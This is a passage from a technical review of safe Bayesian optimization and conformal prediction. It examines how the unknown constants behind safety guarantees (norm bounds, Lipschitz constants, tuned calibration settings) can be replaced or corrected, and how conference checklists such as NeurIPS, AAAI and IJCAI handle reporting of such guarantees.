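Two of their other arguments are weaker. They argue that the chosen settings approach fixed values as the calibration set grows, and so eventually stop depending on the particular data. But when they repeated a similar experiment many times, the chosen penalty averaged 166 with a standard deviation of 594, so it was far from fixed. They also show that coverage stayed near 90% for each of 25 pairs of settings. The theorem already guarantees this for any pair fixed in advance, and the test does not cover the case where a user picks the best pair using the calibration data.

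The paper recommends using separate data for tuning whenever there is enough. Of the seven papers in the table, it gives the fullest account of a changed setting, mostly in just two paragraphs. The account includes the reason for the change, its likely effect and a test.

### How many safe runs a 99% claim needs

Practitioners can reasonably defend constant multipliers by arguing, as Stenger and colleagues do, that they produce useful caution even without a guarantee. The quadrotor's settings show how this can happen, and successful trials on real machines seem to support the argument.

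One of the sixteen safe-exploration studies in the review, a 2019 trial by Wischnewski and colleagues on an autonomous race car, reportedly had safety violations caused by misspecified kernel settings. Even hardware trials with no violations would be weak evidence of safety unless there were many runs. If a method fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of n safe runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe, this chance must be at most 5% when p is 1%, which takes 299 runs without a violation. If one run has a violation, the total required rises to 473.

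| Record without a violation | Runs | Failure rate it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 1 | 95% |
| S.S. Explorer, simulated robot arm, more cautious setting | 55 | 5.3% |
| S.S. Explorer, simulated rover on a grid | 80 | 3.7% |
| Needed for a 99% claim | 299 | 1.0% |

The quadrotor's 30 flights count as one run because SafeOpt's theorem limits the chance of any unsafe trial during a whole run. Claiming that each flight was 99% safe would be much weaker, since if each of the 30 flights had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, 26% of runs would include at least one unsafe flight. The flights are also not independent. The first few stay close to gains already known to be safe, and the riskier ones come when SafeOpt tests gains that could expand the safe set.

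A single safe run is likely even when a method is quite dangerous. On the worst function in the simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, SafeOpt with a beta of 2 still completed 71% of its runs without an unsafe trial. If 20 laboratories each ran it once on a machine that behaved like that function, about 14 would see no unsafe trials. If the other six did not publish, all the published runs would be safe ones.

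Combining results from many machines does not solve the problem, because the theorem's guarantee applies to each function separately. A method that always fails on one machine in a hundred and never on the others would still have a 5% chance of a perfect record on 299 different machines, and the owner of a failing machine would have no protection. The simulated rover's 80 runs have a similar limitation, since they covered eight terrains with ten runs each.

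The settings also have to stay the same throughout. An engineer who lengthens a lengthscale after 100 safe runs has to restart the count, and one who changes it after a violation still has to report the earlier runs. Changing the version of a method can also matter. The version of S.S. Explorer for a grid of positions had no violations in 80 runs, while the version for continuous positions, tested on the same eight terrains but with a different kind of random movement, had violations in almost 7% of runs.

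The full test would be practical for a small quadrotor. At 30 five-second flights per run, 299 runs would take about 12.5 hours of flying, plus time for batteries and repairs. Each run would have to start from the same gains, with no data from earlier runs. An engineer who can accept a 5% failure rate would need only 59 safe runs. But the test is hardest to carry out where safety matters most. A method that fails in 5% of runs would cause about 15 violations in 299 runs, and even one could be unacceptable with a patient or an expensive machine.

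## Safe optimization methods that replace the unknown constants

An engineer who cannot do hundreds of test runs needs a theorem whose conditions can be checked. SafeOpt's theorem requires a confidence multiplier that depends on B, a bound on the function's norm, and nobody knows how to derive B for a real machine. Researchers have proposed several alternatives. LoSBO bases safety on a different property of the function, and Safe-BOCP accepts a limited share of unsafe trials. Other methods estimate B or model the function as a random draw.

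### Safety from slopes and noise limits

LoSBO keeps SafeOpt's search and changes only the rule for admitting new candidates. The rule needs the Lipschitz constant L and a noise limit, E, which no measurement error may exceed. After a measurement y at some input, LoSBO admits every candidate at a distance d for which

y − E − L d ≥ safety threshold

Suppose the threshold is 0, the measurement is 0.8, E is 0.1 and L is 2 per unit of gain. LoSBO then admits every candidate within 0.35 units of the measured one.

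Fiedler and colleagues prove by induction that every trial is safe. The starting inputs are safe by assumption, and at each later step the induction hypothesis covers the candidates already in the safe set. LoSBO adds a new candidate only on the basis of a measurement y at an input it has already tried. The true score at that input is at least y − E, and the new candidate's true score is at most L d lower, so it is at least y − E − L d. The rule requires this lower bound to be at or above the threshold. The argument involves no randomness, so the guarantee has no failure probability.

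The proof also does not use the Gaussian process, so an engineer can freely tune both beta and the kernel in LoSBO, even during a run. The same is true of LoS-GP-UCB, a variant for machines with more settings. SafeOpt needs a grid of candidates, which becomes impractical beyond about three settings. LoS-GP-UCB instead searches the balls around tried inputs that make up the safe set.

LoSBO gives up SafeOpt's other guarantee, that the search eventually gets close to the best result it can safely reach. In SafeOpt, repeated measurements narrow the band, which raises its lower edge and enlarges the safe set. LoSBO uses each measurement on its own and always subtracts the full noise limit, E. If the gains near the border have a true score of 0.05 and E is 0.1, LoSBO can expand from there only when noise pushes a measurement above 0.1, and averaging many measurements would not help.

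Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO can fail to explore properly in some cases, though they saw none in their experiments. They argue that a user could then adjust beta. That would not help in this example, because beta does not affect which candidates LoSBO admits.

In the main experiments, E is twice the real noise limit. This prevents false alarms, in which a safe input gives a measurement below the threshold and triggers, say, an emergency stop. But it also means LoSBO can never expand from an input whose true score is within one real noise limit of the threshold. LoSBO therefore had an extra safety margin when it achieved its perfect safety record in those simulations.

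Assuming that the noise never exceeds a limit E is a strong assumption, because normally distributed noise has no limit. If such noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and E is 0.3, there is a 2.7% chance that at least one of 20 measurements is too high by more than E. Overestimating L harms the search less than greatly overestimating B. Doubling L halves the length of each step, but the search can continue if the candidates are close enough together.

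### The trial on a car

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, extended LoSBO to handle several safety limits and used it to tune the steering controller of an Opel Astra. The car drove laps of a closed track at up to about 55 km/h, and each lap tested one choice of settings. The car had to stay within 2 meters of its planned path. To check for unstable steering, the software also simulated a sudden sideways error of 1 meter, after which the car had to rotate no faster than 0.2 radians per second.

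With one adjustable setting, the search improved performance by 70% in 15 laps. A second search, with three settings, improved on its own starting point by about 28% in 13 laps. No lap broke either limit.

The proof applies to these laps only if the values of L were high enough. For the simulations, Menn and colleagues estimated L from a grid of points and their knowledge of the system. They used 3 for the rotation limit in simulation and 1.5 on the car. They attribute the values on the car to expert knowledge and insights from simulation, but do not explain why the one for the rotation limit was half as large. If the true slope could reach 3, some steps may have been twice as long as the proof allows.

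Faults in the communication protocol also produced some false measurements. Menn and colleagues say the method was robust to them. However, a false value can be wrong by more than E, and the proof does not cover settings that LoSBO accepted as safe because of such a value.

Another problem is that the printed rule for the safe set, read literally, applies the latest measurement around every setting in the set, so one good lap with a setting in the middle would push the whole border outward. The proof applies the measurement only around the setting that produced it, and the software presumably does the same.

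In simulations with 100 runs per experiment, a version of SafeOpt for several limits also had no violations, so the trial is not evidence that LoSBO is safer in practice than SafeOpt. The reasons to prefer LoSBO are that an engineer can form an opinion about L and that refitting the kernel cannot void the guarantee. Menn and colleagues report that such refitting led to violations in two earlier applications of SafeOpt.

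### Norms of random functions

Other researchers keep SafeOpt's confidence band and try to estimate B. Because measurements alone give only a lower limit on the norm, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, generate thousands of random functions that fit the measurements, allowing for noise. Each is a sum of kernel-shaped bumps with random centers and heights, so its norm is easy to compute. PACSBO takes the average norm and adds a margin for having drawn a finite number of functions:

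margin = (highest possible norm − lowest possible norm) × √( ln(2/δ) / (2q) )

Here q is the number of random functions and δ is the allowed probability of an estimate that is too low. With 5,000 functions and a δ of 0.1, the margin is only 1.7% of the range. In an example with a true norm of 1, the bound fell from 5.71 with five measurements to 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50.

The theorem assumes that the true norm is no higher than the average norm of all the random functions the program could draw. Drawing more functions gives a more accurate estimate of that average but doesn't make the assumption true. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, especially if the true norm is very large and there are few measurements.

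The user must also choose a limit on the heights of the bumps, which is almost the same as choosing B. With a limit of 1, the random functions in one example had norms of up to about 10. The norm scales in proportion to the heights, so a limit of 0.04 gives norms of up to about 0.4. In a test with that limit and a true norm of 2, PACSBO stayed safe because a neural network, trained on other artificial functions, predicted a higher norm, not because of the theorem. PACSBO was also published without a proof that the search itself is safe.

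The 2025 method by Tokmak and colleagues supplies that proof and replaces the average with a high percentile. It draws 1,000 random functions, sorts their norms, discards the highest, almost 80 of them, and uses the next highest as B. The neural network's prediction can only raise this value. With their settings, the theorem gives, with 99% confidence, a probability of at least 89% that every trial in a run is safe. SafeOpt's theorem would give a probability of 99% with a valid B and the same δ.

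The 89% also means something different from SafeOpt's probability, which applies to any one function with a norm below B. The 2025 theorem treats the true norm as one more draw from the random functions' norms, so the 89% is an average over machines as well as noise. The method could nearly always underestimate the norm for a particular machine. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this puts them essentially in a Bayesian setting, in which the user starts with a probability distribution over functions.

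### Norms from a dense grid

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, avoid random functions. They measure the true function on finer and finer grids and, for each grid, compute the smallest norm that a function through all the points can have. These norms rise toward the true norm as the spacing between points, h, shrinks. Their theorem shows that for functions somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as a power of h. They fit the curve

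squared norm = c − a hᵇ

to the results and take the square root of c as the estimate. A second procedure adds up the predicted future increases to get an upper bound.

In the 16 test cases where Wenzel and colleagues could calculate a finite true norm, the upper bound was within about 0.6% of it. They write that the second procedure always gave an upper bound, but their results contain one exception, a sine wave with a true norm of 4.49880 and a supposed upper bound of 4.49873. An error this small would hardly matter in practice, but it confirms that the method has no strict guarantee on a finite grid, a step they describe as "to some extent heuristic".

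The method is hard to use for safe optimization mainly because it requires exact measurements over the whole range of inputs, including ones that might be unsafe. The tests used up to 513 points for functions of one input and 6,561 for functions of two. At 30 seconds per run, 6,561 runs would take more than two days, and sampling six gains at the same density would take about 280 billion runs. The theory also doesn't cover the squared exponential kernel.

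The method suits functions that a computer can evaluate. Wenzel and colleagues applied it to a chemical reactor's controller, which is slow to compute, so that engineers could replace the controller with a fast approximation and bound the error. They checked the error bound on a fine grid and found no violations. An engineer could also estimate B from a simulator of a machine, but would then have to assume that the norm for the real machine is not much higher.

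### Ranges of plausible lengthscales

A correct B is not enough if the lengthscale is wrong. A user can work out a range that probably contains the true lengthscale, rather than fitting a single value, and choose a band that is valid for the whole range. Capone, Lederer and Hirche proposed this in 2022. Lübsen and colleagues later extended it to safe optimization that also learns from easier-to-run models of the machine.

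Suppose the true lengthscale of a squared exponential kernel lies between 0.5 and 1. The user enters 0.5 and multiplies B by 1.41 when tuning one gain, or by 8 when tuning six. The band then covers every function whose norm is at most the original B under any lengthscale in that range.

To get the range from data, the user must first choose a prior, a probability distribution over lengthscales. The measurements then shift probability toward lengthscales that fit them. Early measurements are few and close together, so the prior largely determines the range at first. A prior that nearly rules out short lengthscales could make the band too narrow when the search first leaves familiar settings. These methods also treat the function as a random draw from a Gaussian process with one of the plausible lengthscales. A score that changes gently near the starting gains and drops sharply elsewhere may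 not fit any of those lengthscales.

Tokmak and colleagues describe a 2019 alternative by Berkenkamp and colleagues that needs no such prior. It steadily shortens the lengthscale and raises B so that the function space eventually contains the true function. But the method cannot detect when that has happened, so it gives no safety guarantee.

### Sampling the noise or the whole function

The scenario approach, a technique from control engineering, uses random samples to set a bound. After many samples from a distribution, a new sample from it will probably not exceed the largest so far. The theory gives the number of samples needed for a chosen probability.

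*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) applies this approach to measurement noise. SafeOpt's theorem assumes that large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution, which may be false for network delays or radar. The new method assumes only that the user can generate realistic noise. To keep the chance that an error exceeds its bound at or below 10%, with 99.9% confidence over the whole run, it draws 71 noise samples in the first round and 128 in the twentieth.

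The 10% limit applies to each measurement separately, but the confidence band depends on all measurements so far. In 20 rounds, the chance that at least one error exceeds its bound could be as high as 88%. The printed proof assumes that the separate bounds all hold at once, so a cautious user would choose a much lower limit per measurement. The method still needs a known norm, so it replaces only the noise term in beta.

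In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) sample whole functions instead and need no norm bound. The user describes the unknown score as a sum of fixed shapes with random weights. The program draws many of these functions, adjusts each to fit the measurements, and uses the lowest and highest values at every input as the edges of the band. The band contains the true function with the chosen probability if that function comes from the same distribution as the samples.

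The standard theory requires 21,338 sampled functions for an example with 1,000 candidate inputs, an allowed error of 10% and a confidence of 99.9%. A refined version counts the functions that touch an edge of the band. In the example, only 28 did, and 674 functions were enough. The program generated 1,877 in total because it had to try smaller batches first.

Unlike methods that rely on L or B, this one can handle functions with sudden jumps, provided the user includes jumps among the fixed shapes. A user who leaves them out gets no warning. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their way of fitting the samples to the measurements generally does not give the distribution that follows from probability theory. The assumption can therefore fail after the first measurement even if the user's original description was correct. They leave the effects of a wrong description to future work.

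The safety theorem covers each trial separately. With an allowed error of 10% per trial, it permits an average of two unsafe trials in a run of 20. To guarantee 95% safety for the whole run, the user would have to lower the allowed error to 0.25% per trial, which would require roughly 40 times as many sampled functions.

### A budget of unsafe trials

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) introduces Safe-BOCP, which assumes nothing about the safety function except that some inputs are known to be safe at the start. The user sets alpha, the largest acceptable share of unsafe trials. As in adaptive conformal inference, an unsafe trial widens the confidence band for the next one, and safe trials gradually narrow it. If the band becomes wide enough, only the inputs known to be safe remain eligible for the next trial.

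If the safety measurements are exact, the share of unsafe trials over the whole run is at most alpha for any function. With noisy measurements, this bound holds with a probability the user chooses, but the user must know a limit on how likely large measurement errors are. The kernel and its lengthscale affect how well the search works, but they cannot void this guarantee.

With an alpha of 0.1, a run of 50 trials can include up to five unsafe ones. The user cannot get SafeOpt's guarantee by making alpha tiny. An alpha below 1/50 allows no unsafe trials in 50, and without any assumption about untried inputs, the method can ensure that only by never leaving the starting set.

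Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to limit how many of the candidate drugs it tests have side effects. A budget for violations makes sense there if the side effects are mild, but the guarantee limits only the number of violations, so a death counts the same as a rash. A budget would also suit a robot that can fall over without damage. For spinal cord therapy or an expensive machine, even one permitted violation may be too many.

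### Whether the assumption has only moved

| Method | What the user must assume | Who could check it | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoSBO | A slope limit and a noise limit | An engineer who knows the machine and its sensors | No unsafe trials, with certainty |
| PACSBO | The true norm is at most the average norm of random functions | Nobody, for a single machine | A valid B with high probability; no proof for the search |
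| Norm estimate of 2025 | The true norm and the random functions' norms share a distribution | Someone with data from many similar machines | No unsafe trials in a run, with a chosen probability over machines and noise |
| Norm estimate from a dense grid | Smoothness, and exact, safe measurements everywhere | A programmer with full access to the function | None on a finite grid |
| Ranges of lengthscales | A prior over lengthscales, and a function drawn from a Gaussian process | Someone with data from many similar machines | A valid band with high probability, averaged over functions |
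| Sampled noise | A known norm and a realistic noise generator | A sensor specialist for the noise; nobody for the norm | A valid band with a chosen probability |
| Sampled functions | The true function and the samples share a distribution | Someone with data from many similar machines | Each trial is safe with a chosen probability |
| Safe-BOCP | A limit on large measurement errors, if there is noise | A sensor specialist | A limited share of unsafe trials |

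One objection to these methods is that they only replace one unknown with another. Tokmak and colleagues write that LoSBO's Lipschitz constant is also unknown and about as hard to estimate as the norm. Fiedler and colleagues agree that users cannot rely on trials on the machine to estimate either this constant or B.

A method that guarantees no unsafe trials and still leaves the starting set must assume something about inputs that nobody has measured, since the function could drop suddenly at any of them. Safe-BOCP avoids such an assumption only because its guarantee is weaker and allows some unsafe trials.

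But the assumptions differ in how much people can know about them. A Lipschitz constant has physical units, and an engineer can compare it with a simulation or with experience of similar cars. Measurements can also expose a bad value, because two results that differ by more than L d + 2E prove that L or E is too small, though this evidence may arrive only with the first unsafe trial. Measurements can refute a norm bound too, but an engineer has no comparable way to choose one beforehand.

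For a single machine, an assumption about random functions is hardly easier to judge than a norm bound. A manufacturer that tunes hundreds of similar motors could test the assumption against past results, but the published trials had no such records. Three of them tuned the same two numbers in a pendulum's controller. The lengthscale was 0.1 in the PACSBO trial, 0.2 in the 2025 trial and 0.01 in the 2026 trial, although the last method uses the kernel somewhat differently. None of the trials had an unsafe result, so they don't indicate which lengthscale was right.

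LoSBO is therefore the most convincing replacement when a machine's score changes gradually with its settings and its sensor error has a known limit. For a machine that may fail abruptly, a valid L could be so large that LoSBO would barely move from the starting settings.

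## Statistical procedures that allow tuning and keep coverage

Safe Bayesian optimization has to assume something about inputs that nobody has measured. The problem is easier for conformal prediction, where tuning on the calibration data voids the guarantee only because the search has already adapted to those examples. Several procedures avoid or correct this without relying on an unknown constant, but they usually produce larger prediction sets, and some also change what the guarantee means.

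### A third data split

The simplest fix is to keep the tuning data separate from the calibration data. Yang and Kuchibhotla's second algorithm trains K models on one part of the data, picks the one with the smallest prediction sets on a second part, and computes the threshold from a third. The model is fixed before the third part is used, so the usual rank argument applies and coverage is at least 1 − α. The user can try any number of candidates on the tuning data, even by hand, but anyone who goes back to tuning after seeing the calibrated sets needs fresh calibration data.

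Splitting the held-out data leaves fewer examples for each step. In *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024) compared splitting with calibrating the best single model on all the held-out data. They used half of the held-out examples to choose among 200 regression models and the other half to calibrate the chosen model. With 50 held-out examples, splitting made the intervals 14% to 32% wider, depending on the data set. With 600, the difference was about 3% in several tests.

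Some of the extra width at 50 examples comes from rounding. With 25 examples left for calibration and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 24th smallest score, which gives 92.3% coverage and wider intervals than the target requires.

Wu and colleagues tested how to divide a fixed number of images between tuning and calibration. Average coverage and set size hardly changed as the tuning share rose from 20% to 80%. But with fewer images left for calibration, the size of the largest sets became less predictable, and the standard deviation of the 95th-percentile set size rose from 2.8 to 5.7 labels. They recommend adding tuning data only until the search keeps picking the same candidate, and using the rest for calibration.

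Their results also leave open whether tuning helps enough to justify using any data for it. On ImageNet-A, searching 16 candidates gave an average of 25.26 labels per set, while one fixed candidate gave 25.05, though the search did make the largest sets smaller. On the diabetes data, the tuned intervals had an average width of 1.914, against 1.920 for ordinary conformal prediction.

A third data split is the sensible default for anyone with several hundred held-out examples, because it is easy to check and doesn't restrict how they tune.

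### Selection that includes the new example

With less data, a user can select a model and calibrate it on the same examples, provided the selection treats the new example exactly like the others. Its label is unknown, so the method by Liang and colleagues tries every possible label in turn:

1. Add the new input, with the candidate label, to the calibration data.
2. Pick the model that gives the smallest sets on this enlarged data.
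3. Keep the candidate label if its score is within that model's threshold.

When the candidate is the true label, the selection uses all n + 1 examples in the same way, so the rank argument holds and coverage is at least 1 − α.

The user does not have to repeat the search for every possible number. With ordinary regression errors as scores, the result is a union of intervals, one for each model that could still have been selected once the new example was included. Suppose the selected model predicts 10, another model that could have been selected predicts 12, and both have a threshold of 3. The intervals run from 7 to 13 and from 9 to 15, so the method returns 7 to 15. The correction adds little width if the leading models make similar predictions. If they disagree a lot, the result may be several separate intervals.

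The table shows one of the simulations, in which the inputs included many extreme values. The target coverage was 90%, and widths are scaled so that the best single model has a width of 1.

| Held-out examples | Coverage without correction | Width without correction | Width with a third split | Width with symmetric selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.6% | 0.74 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 84.9% | 0.91 | 1.22 | 1.08 |
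| 200 | 86.6% | 0.93 | 1.12 | 1.04 |

Both corrected methods reached the target. On real protein-structure data, with 400 candidates and 500 held-out examples, the gap in width between them was much smaller. Symmetric selection gave a width of 14.18 and the third split gave 14.44. Selection without correction gave 13.56, but its coverage was 88.1%.

Another option is to select and calibrate on the same data, then lower alpha by the worst-case loss of coverage from Yang and Kuchibhotla's proof. This is valid but very conservative. With 100 examples and two models, the corrected alpha is below zero, so every interval is infinite. On the protein data, the intervals were 41% wider than those of the best single model.

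Symmetric selection is therefore the better choice when data are scarce and the candidates are a fixed list of trained models. It does not work for tuning by hand, because the program must repeat the selection with the new example included.

### Choosing a different model for each input

Sometimes no single model is best for every input. But taking the smallest of ten prediction sets for each input can destroy coverage, as an earlier example showed. Hegazy and colleagues limit the loss of coverage by choosing the set at random and capping how strongly the choice may favor small sets.

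The user first gives each model a fixed weight, such as 1/10 for each of ten models. For a new input, the rule may choose a model with probability at most e^η times its weight, plus some extra probability that adds up to no more than τ over all models. If each model's sets miss the true label with probability at most α, then

probability of a miss after selection ≤ α e^η + τ

Without the extra probability, the rule picks any model at most e^η times as often as a rule that does not depend on the sets. Under that second rule, the selected model's set misses with probability at most α, so under the first it misses with probability at most e^η α. The extra probability adds at most τ, which gives a total of at most e^η α + τ.

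With ten models, equal weights and a τ of zero, the user can choose how much freedom to buy:

| e^η | What the rule does | Alpha each model needs for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores the sets and picks any model | 0.10 |
| 2 | Picks one of the five smallest sets at random | 0.05 |
| 10 | Always picks the smallest set | 0.01 |

In the last row, η is the logarithm of the number of models. This case is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error equally among the models. The bound is exact in the worst case.

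Whether the freedom to choose a model makes up for the correction it requires depends on the models. In one example, the true curve is V-shaped and each of two straight-line models is right on one side only. Even with the full correction, the sets from either model alone were about 30% wider than those from selection. On a bicycle rental data set, however, stable selection gave larger sets than its competitors. Another drawback is that the choice is random, so two runs on the same patient could give different sets. Hegazy and colleagues offer a version without this randomness, but its bound on misses is twice as large.

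They also describe a method that needs more data but restores coverage of 1 − α without inflating the individual sets. The selection rule uses a separate data set to predict which model will give a small set for each input. The program then applies this rule to every calibration example, finds where the example's score ranks under the chosen model, and uses those ranks as the scores for calibration. This method gave the smallest sets overall in their main experiments.

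*Localized conformal model selection* (Wang and Wang, 2026) avoids the extra split by treating every calibration example as if it were the new one. For each example, the method computes the shortest and longest interval that each model could give, depending on the unknown outcome, and keeps every model whose interval could be the shortest. It then chooses the confidence levels so that coverage holds whichever of these models has the shortest interval. On a curve that oscillates faster and faster, the intervals were 30% to 32% shorter than those of the best single model when noise was low. With three times the noise, they were 8% or 9% shorter, and in some other tests the method did slightly worse than the best single model. The method also takes much more computation than ordinary conformal prediction.

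### E-values for an alpha chosen afterwards

Unlike these methods, the e-values of Gauthier and colleagues help the physician who wants to relax her coverage level after seeing the list of diagnoses. Each e-value is a candidate label's score divided by the average of that score and all n calibration scores, where no score may be negative. For the true label, this ratio has an expected value of 1, because exchangeability gives all n + 1 scores the same expected share of the total.

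The prediction set leaves out every label whose ratio is at least 1/α. If a miss again counts as 1/α and a success as 0, the count never exceeds the true label's ratio, so the count's average is at most 1 however the user chose α.

This is the ordinary coverage guarantee if alpha is fixed. When alpha is not fixed, the guarantee still allows the earlier worst case, in which the physician misses the right diagnosis in 20% of the hard cases for which she reports an alpha of 2%, as long as she never misses it in the other cases.

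E-values can also make the sets much larger. Gauthier and colleagues write that the sets are generally slightly larger for a fixed alpha, but the difference depends on the score. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration examples, the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is the absolute error. At an alpha of 0.1, ordinary conformal prediction gives intervals of about ±1.6, while the e-value method gives about ±8.1. Scores that grow faster for large errors would narrow this gap.

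The user can tune the choice of alpha on the calibration data itself. Gauthier and colleagues train a neural network that picks alpha for each input, balancing the size of the prediction set against the risk that it misses the true label. They train it by leaving out one calibration example at a time and treating it as the new example. The score function must still be fixed beforehand.

Koning and van Meer (2026), in *Fuzzy Prediction Sets*, suggest reporting the e-values directly. The user can then exclude each label at a level of 1 divided by its e-value. Averages of e-values stay valid however the models are related, so averaging is another way to combine ten models. Suppose each model produces a 99% set. A label outside just one of the sets has an average e-value of 10, so the user can exclude it at a level of 10%. A label outside five sets can be excluded at 2%, and one outside all ten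 at 1%. The 10% level is the same as the Bonferroni result, but the 2% and 1% levels also show how strong the evidence against a label is.

E-values make sense when people will in practice adjust alpha case by case. Someone who can commit to one alpha gets smaller prediction sets from ordinary conformal prediction.

### Learn-then-Test

The methods so far all produce prediction sets. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, introduced a procedure that can limit almost any measurable error rate. It treats each candidate setting as a hypothesis to be tested:

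1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each one, assume that its true risk is above the limit, α.
3. Calculate a p-value, which is an upper bound on the chance of seeing calibration results this good if that assumption were true.
4. Accept the settings whose p-values are small enough, after correcting for the number of tests.
5. Use any accepted setting. If there are none, use none.

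Suppose a hospital wants its tumor-detection software to miss at most 10% of tumors. The software has ten sensitivity settings. On 1,000 independent calibration scans, each with one tumor, the settings miss 41, 48, 56, 63, 70, 78, 83, 89, 96 and 108 tumors, from the most sensitive to the least.

Nine of the ten settings have an observed miss rate below 10%. The least sensitive of these, with 96 misses, could easily have a true rate above 10%. For an error probability, δ, of 5%, the Bonferroni correction requires each p-value to be at most 0.5%. Under the exact binomial test, only settings with at most 75 misses meet this threshold, which leaves the first five. With probability at least 95%, all five have a true miss rate of at most 10%. The hospital can therefore choose the one with the fewest false alarms, even if it counts the false alarms on the same scans.

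The choice of test matters more here than the correction. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a simpler formula for the p-value, exp(−2m(α − observed risk)²), where m is the number of examples. The formula works for any loss between 0 and 1, but with it only the first two settings in this example would be accepted. Testing a single setting, which needs no correction, would raise the number of misses allowed by the binomial test only from 75 to 84.

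The hospital can do better by fixing the order of the tests in advance. It starts with the most sensitive setting, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. It would then accept the first seven settings. No further correction is needed, because the hospital can accept a bad setting only if it accepts the first bad one in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

This guarantee also differs from ordinary conformal prediction's, which holds on average over calibration sets. Here there is a 95% chance that the hospital's own calibration set has led to an acceptable setting. That is closer to what someone who calibrates only once wants to know, and it is why there is a margin between 75 misses and 100.

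The procedure works even if the risk does not rise or fall steadily with the setting, and it can enforce several limits at once. It computes a p-value for each limit and uses the largest. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested about a million pairs of settings for an image classifier that should reject unfamiliar images. The limits were to reject at most 5% of familiar images and to cover the true label for 99% of the rest. With 8,000 calibration images and a δ of 10%, one version of the procedure broke a limit in 10% of the trials, the most that δ allows. The classifier still rejected more than 99% of the images from a different collection.

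Later work has mostly tried to waste less of that allowance. Pareto Testing first searches for settings that no other setting beats on every objective, then tests only those. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) applies Learn-then-Test to wireless networks, where a setting might control how fairly a scheduler treats its users. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) cites extensions that limit a quantile of the loss instead of its average, or that supplement the labeled data with a model's predictions.

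### Robustness certificates and learning agents

Learn-then-Test also works for a smoothed classifier if the claim concerns a whole population of images. The candidates could be ten noise levels, and the loss could be 1 whenever the procedure fails to certify the correct label at a radius of 0.5. The method then limits how often an accepted noise level fails in this way on new images. A third data split can serve the same purpose. Neither approach makes it valid to change the noise level from image to image. Ordinary conformal coverage does not extend to attacked images, because they are not exchangeable with the clean calibration images.

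In reinforcement learning, Learn-then-Test suits policies that have finished training. Suppose an engineer tests ten such policies, the cost of an episode lies between 0 and 1,000, and the expected cost must not exceed 25. If a policy's observed average is 15, accepting it with a δ of 5% takes about 26,500 episodes with the simple formula and about 2,200 with the sharper bound that Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend. Such testing is practical in a simulator, but on a real robot the engineer would have to run the unsafe policies too in order to find out that they fail. The result also applies only to the tested policies, not to new ones trained with the same settings and a different seed.

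While a policy is still learning, its earlier results change its behavior and therefore the situations it meets next, so its episodes are neither independent nor exchangeable. The standard guarantees of the third split, symmetric selection, the e-value method and Learn-then-Test do not apply to such data. Stable selection is the exception, because its bound requires only that each predictor have a valid guarantee of its own. For example, it can choose among several predictors that use adaptive conformal inference if each has a long-run miss rate of at most α on the data that arrive. The long-run miss rate after selection is then at most α e^η + τ, averaged over the random choices.

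## Existing rules for reporting guarantees

Readers can check a safety claim only if they know which theorem it relies on and which settings were used. Conferences and standards bodies already ask researchers to report some of this. One way to test their rules is to apply them to a hypothetical paper that proves SafeOpt's theorem, reports no unsafe trials when tuning a real machine with a beta of 2, and calls the method safe.

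### Conference checklists

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires every author to complete a checklist (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification. NeurIPS rejects papers that omit the checklist and publishes the answers with accepted papers. Four of the questions matter for the imaginary paper.

| Question | Answer the authors could honestly give |
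|---|---|
| Does the paper state all assumptions and give a complete proof for each theoretical result? | Yes, in the appendix |
| Does it specify the hyperparameters and how the authors chose them? | Yes, beta is 2, as in earlier work |
| Do the abstract and introduction reflect the paper's scope? | Yes, if "safe" refers to the theorem; no, if it refers to the trials |
| Does it discuss limitations? | Yes, SafeOpt becomes slow with more than three gains |

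None of the questions covers whether the experiments met the theorem's conditions. An author or reviewer would notice the problem only by comparing the first answer with the second. The guidance on limitations could prompt this comparison, because NeurIPS tells authors to consider how their assumptions "might be violated in practice". It also tells reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations, so admitting that a beta of 2 voids the guarantee should not count against a paper.

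Another question is whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example in failed or preliminary runs. The answer could reveal a large hyperparameter search, but not how many violations the search caused.

AAAI (2025), an artificial intelligence society, asked for more detail about tuning in the checklist for its January 2026 conference. Authors had to report how many values they tried for each hyperparameter, the range of those values, and the criterion they used to choose. These answers would reveal a search over beta, but authors who copied the value 2 from an earlier paper would report trying only one value.

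Another question on the same checklist is whether experiments demonstrate that all theoretical claims hold. The imaginary authors could answer yes because they saw no unsafe trials, even though they tested a version of SafeOpt that the theorem doesn't cover. For its February 2027 conference, AAAI requires a completed checklist and considers reproducibility when deciding whether to accept each paper.

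The *Reproducibility* guidelines of IJCAI, another large conference, set three grades for papers. A paper must state its assumptions formally to get the middle grade, but reporting the range of hyperparameter values tried is required only for the top grade. Authors do not have to submit the form.

The imaginary paper could pass all three checklists, largely because their main purpose is to let others repeat the work. Another laboratory could easily repeat an experiment with a beta of 2, but it would have no guarantee either.

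### Robustness standards

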